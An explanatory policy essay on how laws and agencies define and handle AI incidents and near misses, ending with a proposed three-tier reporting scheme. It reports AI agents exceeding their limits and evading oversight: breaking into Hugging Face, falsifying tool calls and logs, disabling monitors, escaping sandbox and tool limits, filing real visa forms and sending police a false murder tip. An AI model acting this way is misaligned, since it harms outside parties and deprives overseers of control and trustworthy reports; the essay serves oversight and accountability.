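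California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft or alteration of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control over a model count only if someone is hurt or killed as a result. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, meaning a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

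SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no harm results. An agent that falsified its logs and prepared an attack, then called it off, could in theory qualify. But the deception must show that a catastrophe has become materially more likely, and it must occur outside a test designed to provoke it. Very few cases in which a model stops itself would meet both conditions.

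New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Both shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but define reportable events essentially as California does (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026), so regulators will hear about the same few events sooner.

These laws also place the duty to report on the model's developer. If the online shop's agent nearly deletes 41,000 accounts, the shop knows, but the developer may not. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that reporting should cover everyone who supplies or deploys a model. Broader coverage matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's knowledge.

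### Incidents, hazards and two test cases

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definitions many governments draw on, separates AI incidents from AI hazards. An incident is an event in which an AI system leads to harm to people, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, so a near miss counts as a hazard.

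Wei and Heim use the same words differently. They define a hazard as a condition of the system, such as a database account with too many permissions, and a near miss as a kind of incident. A company that reports "hazard" counts to two organisations with different definitions could be counting the wrong events for one of them.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how high the legal thresholds are. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, yet California officials said the attack did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The clause on deception may come closest to applying, because some agents had falsified tool calls, but the small tests that METR found are weak evidence of a greater risk of catastrophe. Fischer and Presta write that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the three states' thresholds.

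In Europe, OpenAI did report the attack. The AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It's unclear whether OpenAI had to report at all, because the attack didn't clearly cause any of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

The shop's cancelled deletion falls well below these thresholds, because the agent neither harmed anyone nor deceived its developer.

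| Rule or definition | Agents break into Hugging Face | Agent cancels the deletion of 41,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Disputed | Not reportable |
| California's SB 53 | Not reportable, according to officials | Not reportable |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Probably not reportable | Not reportable |
| OECD definitions | Incident, if the break-in counts as harm to property or rights | Hazard |
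| US federal practices (voluntary) | Control incident | Probably a control near-miss |

### The federal practices

The last row of the table refers to *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which the US standards, intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published in October 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. The document defines a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator imposed. A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

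These definitions don't depend on harm to outsiders, so some events that safety engineers would log as near misses are already control incidents. If an agent switches off a monitor and then switches it back on before anything goes wrong, it has still compromised its operator's oversight. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had found models using various sandbox misconfigurations, none of which led to a compromise of outside systems. Whether these events were control incidents depends on how significant the models' actions were and what limits the operator had set.

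A developer that used the federal definition for its own log would also miss some events that belong there. The agencies treat an action that follows an attacker's planted text as instructed, so it can't be the primary cause of a control incident. An agent that ignores such text therefore doesn't count as having avoided a control incident, even if the text got past a filter and obeying it would have been disastrous.

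NIST, NSA and CISA ask companies to set criteria and severity scores for both control incidents and near-misses, and to build ways to halt an agent quickly when either occurs. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), the practices also create channels for sharing both with the three agencies. A common severity scale is still listed as future work. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also named collecting evidence and sharing incident information as areas to develop.

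In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose any incident caused by their models immediately and to repair the damage promptly. Hoefer writes that it then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. But no federal law clearly requires companies to report AI breakouts, so it is uncertain what would happen to a developer that didn't report one.

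### What Anthropic disclosed in October

The White House made its demand after Anthropic had briefed it on a new set of cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
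- using link shorteners to escape the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins it reported earlier. In one, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a State Department form found the real one after the copy failed to load. Models filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way, and the department processed none of them. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*).

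None of these events was a near miss, because the models had already sent the forms or run the commands. They show how late an outside organisation may hear about an agent's behaviour. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that US authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the false tip. The model sent it in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard in early October. Most of the delay therefore came before Anthropic knew. A deadline that starts at discovery, as California's does, would hardly have shortened the delay, but better monitoring could have. When a model stops itself, the event is even easier to miss, because nobody outside the developer receives a message that could alert them.

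Other delays came after discovery. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

Anthropic describes the October disclosure as part of an effort to publish "more frequent standalone reports" on model behaviour. These would supplement the system cards it releases with new models and the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. Fixed criteria for reporting near misses matter as much as frequent reports. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether a report with fewer cases reflects a safer model or stricter criteria.

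### Proposals for near misses

The strongest proposal, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, is that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to events during training, evaluation and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the most serious incidents and near misses. GovAI also wants rules on what data developers must preserve, and trials of "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage candid, early reports.

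Preserving data is particularly important for stops. If a company deletes a trajectory after 30 days because the run ended safely, nobody can replay it when a similar run later causes harm.

Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine safety-critical industries and include near misses among the incidents that a reporting system could collect. They regard aviation's system as the gold standard for voluntary reporting. They find that systems run by agencies without regulatory powers are generally non-punitive and aimed at learning, and may be trusted more. Regulators sometimes have a reason not to ask for reports that could make them look bad. These findings suggest that most near misses should go to a body that can't fine the developer, while events that caused harm should go to a regulator.

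METR wants AI companies to log misbehaviour systematically and investigate the worst cases in depth, preferably led by independent researchers. It had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Its proposal concerns incidents rather than near misses, but it also wants investigators to ask whether an agent would have done something worse under different circumstances, and replaying cases in which an agent stopped can help answer that. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so nobody could do one for every cancelled command.

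### Objections to reporting near misses

The most obvious difficulty is the number of possible cases. Anthropic's first scan of 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million. Spending ten minutes on each of those would take a regulator's staff about 1.5 million hours, or more than 800 working years, so a duty to report every suspicious run would be impractical. A duty that applied only after the company had confirmed a near miss and tested the remaining barriers would produce far fewer reports. For comparison, NASA already handles more than 100,000 aviation reports a year.

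Companies also have legitimate reasons to keep a full trajectory secret, since it can reveal a customer's files, the design of a test or the abilities of an unreleased model. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, which reduces the risk of sending details to the state. Most readers outside the company need to know what failed and whether the same thing could happen elsewhere, and they don't need the full trajectory for that.

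Security is a better reason for holding back details, at least for a while. A report that an agent found an open route into a hospital's network could help an attacker use that route. In October, Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. But a developer should tell the affected organisation immediately, and publish the details only after the weakness is fixed.

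The hardest objection to answer is that reporting can penalise the companies that search most thoroughly. Suppose Company A has 100 near misses and finds 90 of them by reviewing all its runs. Company B has 300 but reviews only 5% of its runs, so an equally good monitor finds about 14. A journalist comparing the published counts would conclude that A was more than six times as dangerous, although B had three times as many near misses. Readers could correct for this if both companies also published the share of runs they reviewed and the share of planted stops their monitors found.

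Legal risk may also discourage companies from reporting. Hoefer points out that a candid report may show what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to another safety team. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law already gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting. A safe harbour would help, but if it protected everything in a report, a company could escape responsibility by confessing. Aviation's approach, which limits immunity to inadvertent violations reported promptly, would be a better model. The company could still face penalties for the harm or for ignoring a known fault.

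### A scheme with three tiers

These objections apply mainly to schemes that treat all near misses alike. A tiered scheme could keep most near-miss reports inside the developer and still give outsiders useful information.

| Tier | Which near misses | What leaves the company |
|---|---|---|
| Internal log | All of them | Nothing, unless a regulator or investigator asks |
| Statistics | A random sample of those not reported singly | Quarterly figures on causes, how far runs had gone and which barriers remained |
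| Single report | The few that meet any of the conditions below | A description of the event, its cause and the repair, within 15 days of discovery |

The scheme covers neither ordinary refusals nor incidents. If an agent has already broken into a company's systems, the developer needs to tell that company, even if the agent then stopped itself.

A company should report a near miss singly if any of these is true:

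- The event had more than a 10% chance of ending in serious harm to people or organisations outside the company. Any barrier that nobody has tested counts as failed.
- Before it stopped, the agent deceived its overseers, altered a log or disabled a monitor.
- The same fault could affect other companies, for example because it lies in a widely used sandbox.
- The near miss happened again after a repair that was meant to prevent it.

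The rule about untested barriers gives engineers a reason to test them. Without the rule, a company could keep an event in the lowest tier by never checking whether its backup worked. The 10% threshold is a matter of judgment, and a company should use a lower one if the harm could include deaths.

The online shop's cancelled deletion would qualify for a single report. The agent failed to stop in 18% of replays, nothing else would have prevented the deletion, and 41,000 customers would have lost their accounts for good. The shop should send the case to the model's developer, which can pass the report on after checking whether its other customers' agents make the same mistake. If the agent had been using a read-only account, the same draft would normally stay in the internal log, because the deletion would have been very unlikely to succeed.

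Suppose a developer logs 300 near misses a month and 3 of them meet a condition for individual reporting. Ten such developers would send the receiving agency 360 reports a year, which a small staff could read. NIST would be a natural choice for the agency because it sets standards but doesn't regulate AI developers.

The developer then draws 50 of the other 297 at random and examines them thoroughly, with barrier tests and replays. If 10 of the 50 came from accounts with too many permissions, that cause probably accounts for between 35 and 95 of the 297. This estimate is rough, but it is accurate enough to show that permissions need attention, and it takes a sixth of the work of examining all 297. The published figures should also include the total number of runs, the share reviewed and the share of planted stops found.

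The sample also helps address a weakness of the scheme, which is that the developer decides which events to report singly. An outside reviewer could reclassify the same 50 cases under a confidentiality agreement. If the reviewer found one that the developer should have reported singly, there would probably be about six such cases among the 297, though an estimate based on one case is very rough. The developer would then have to review the rest.
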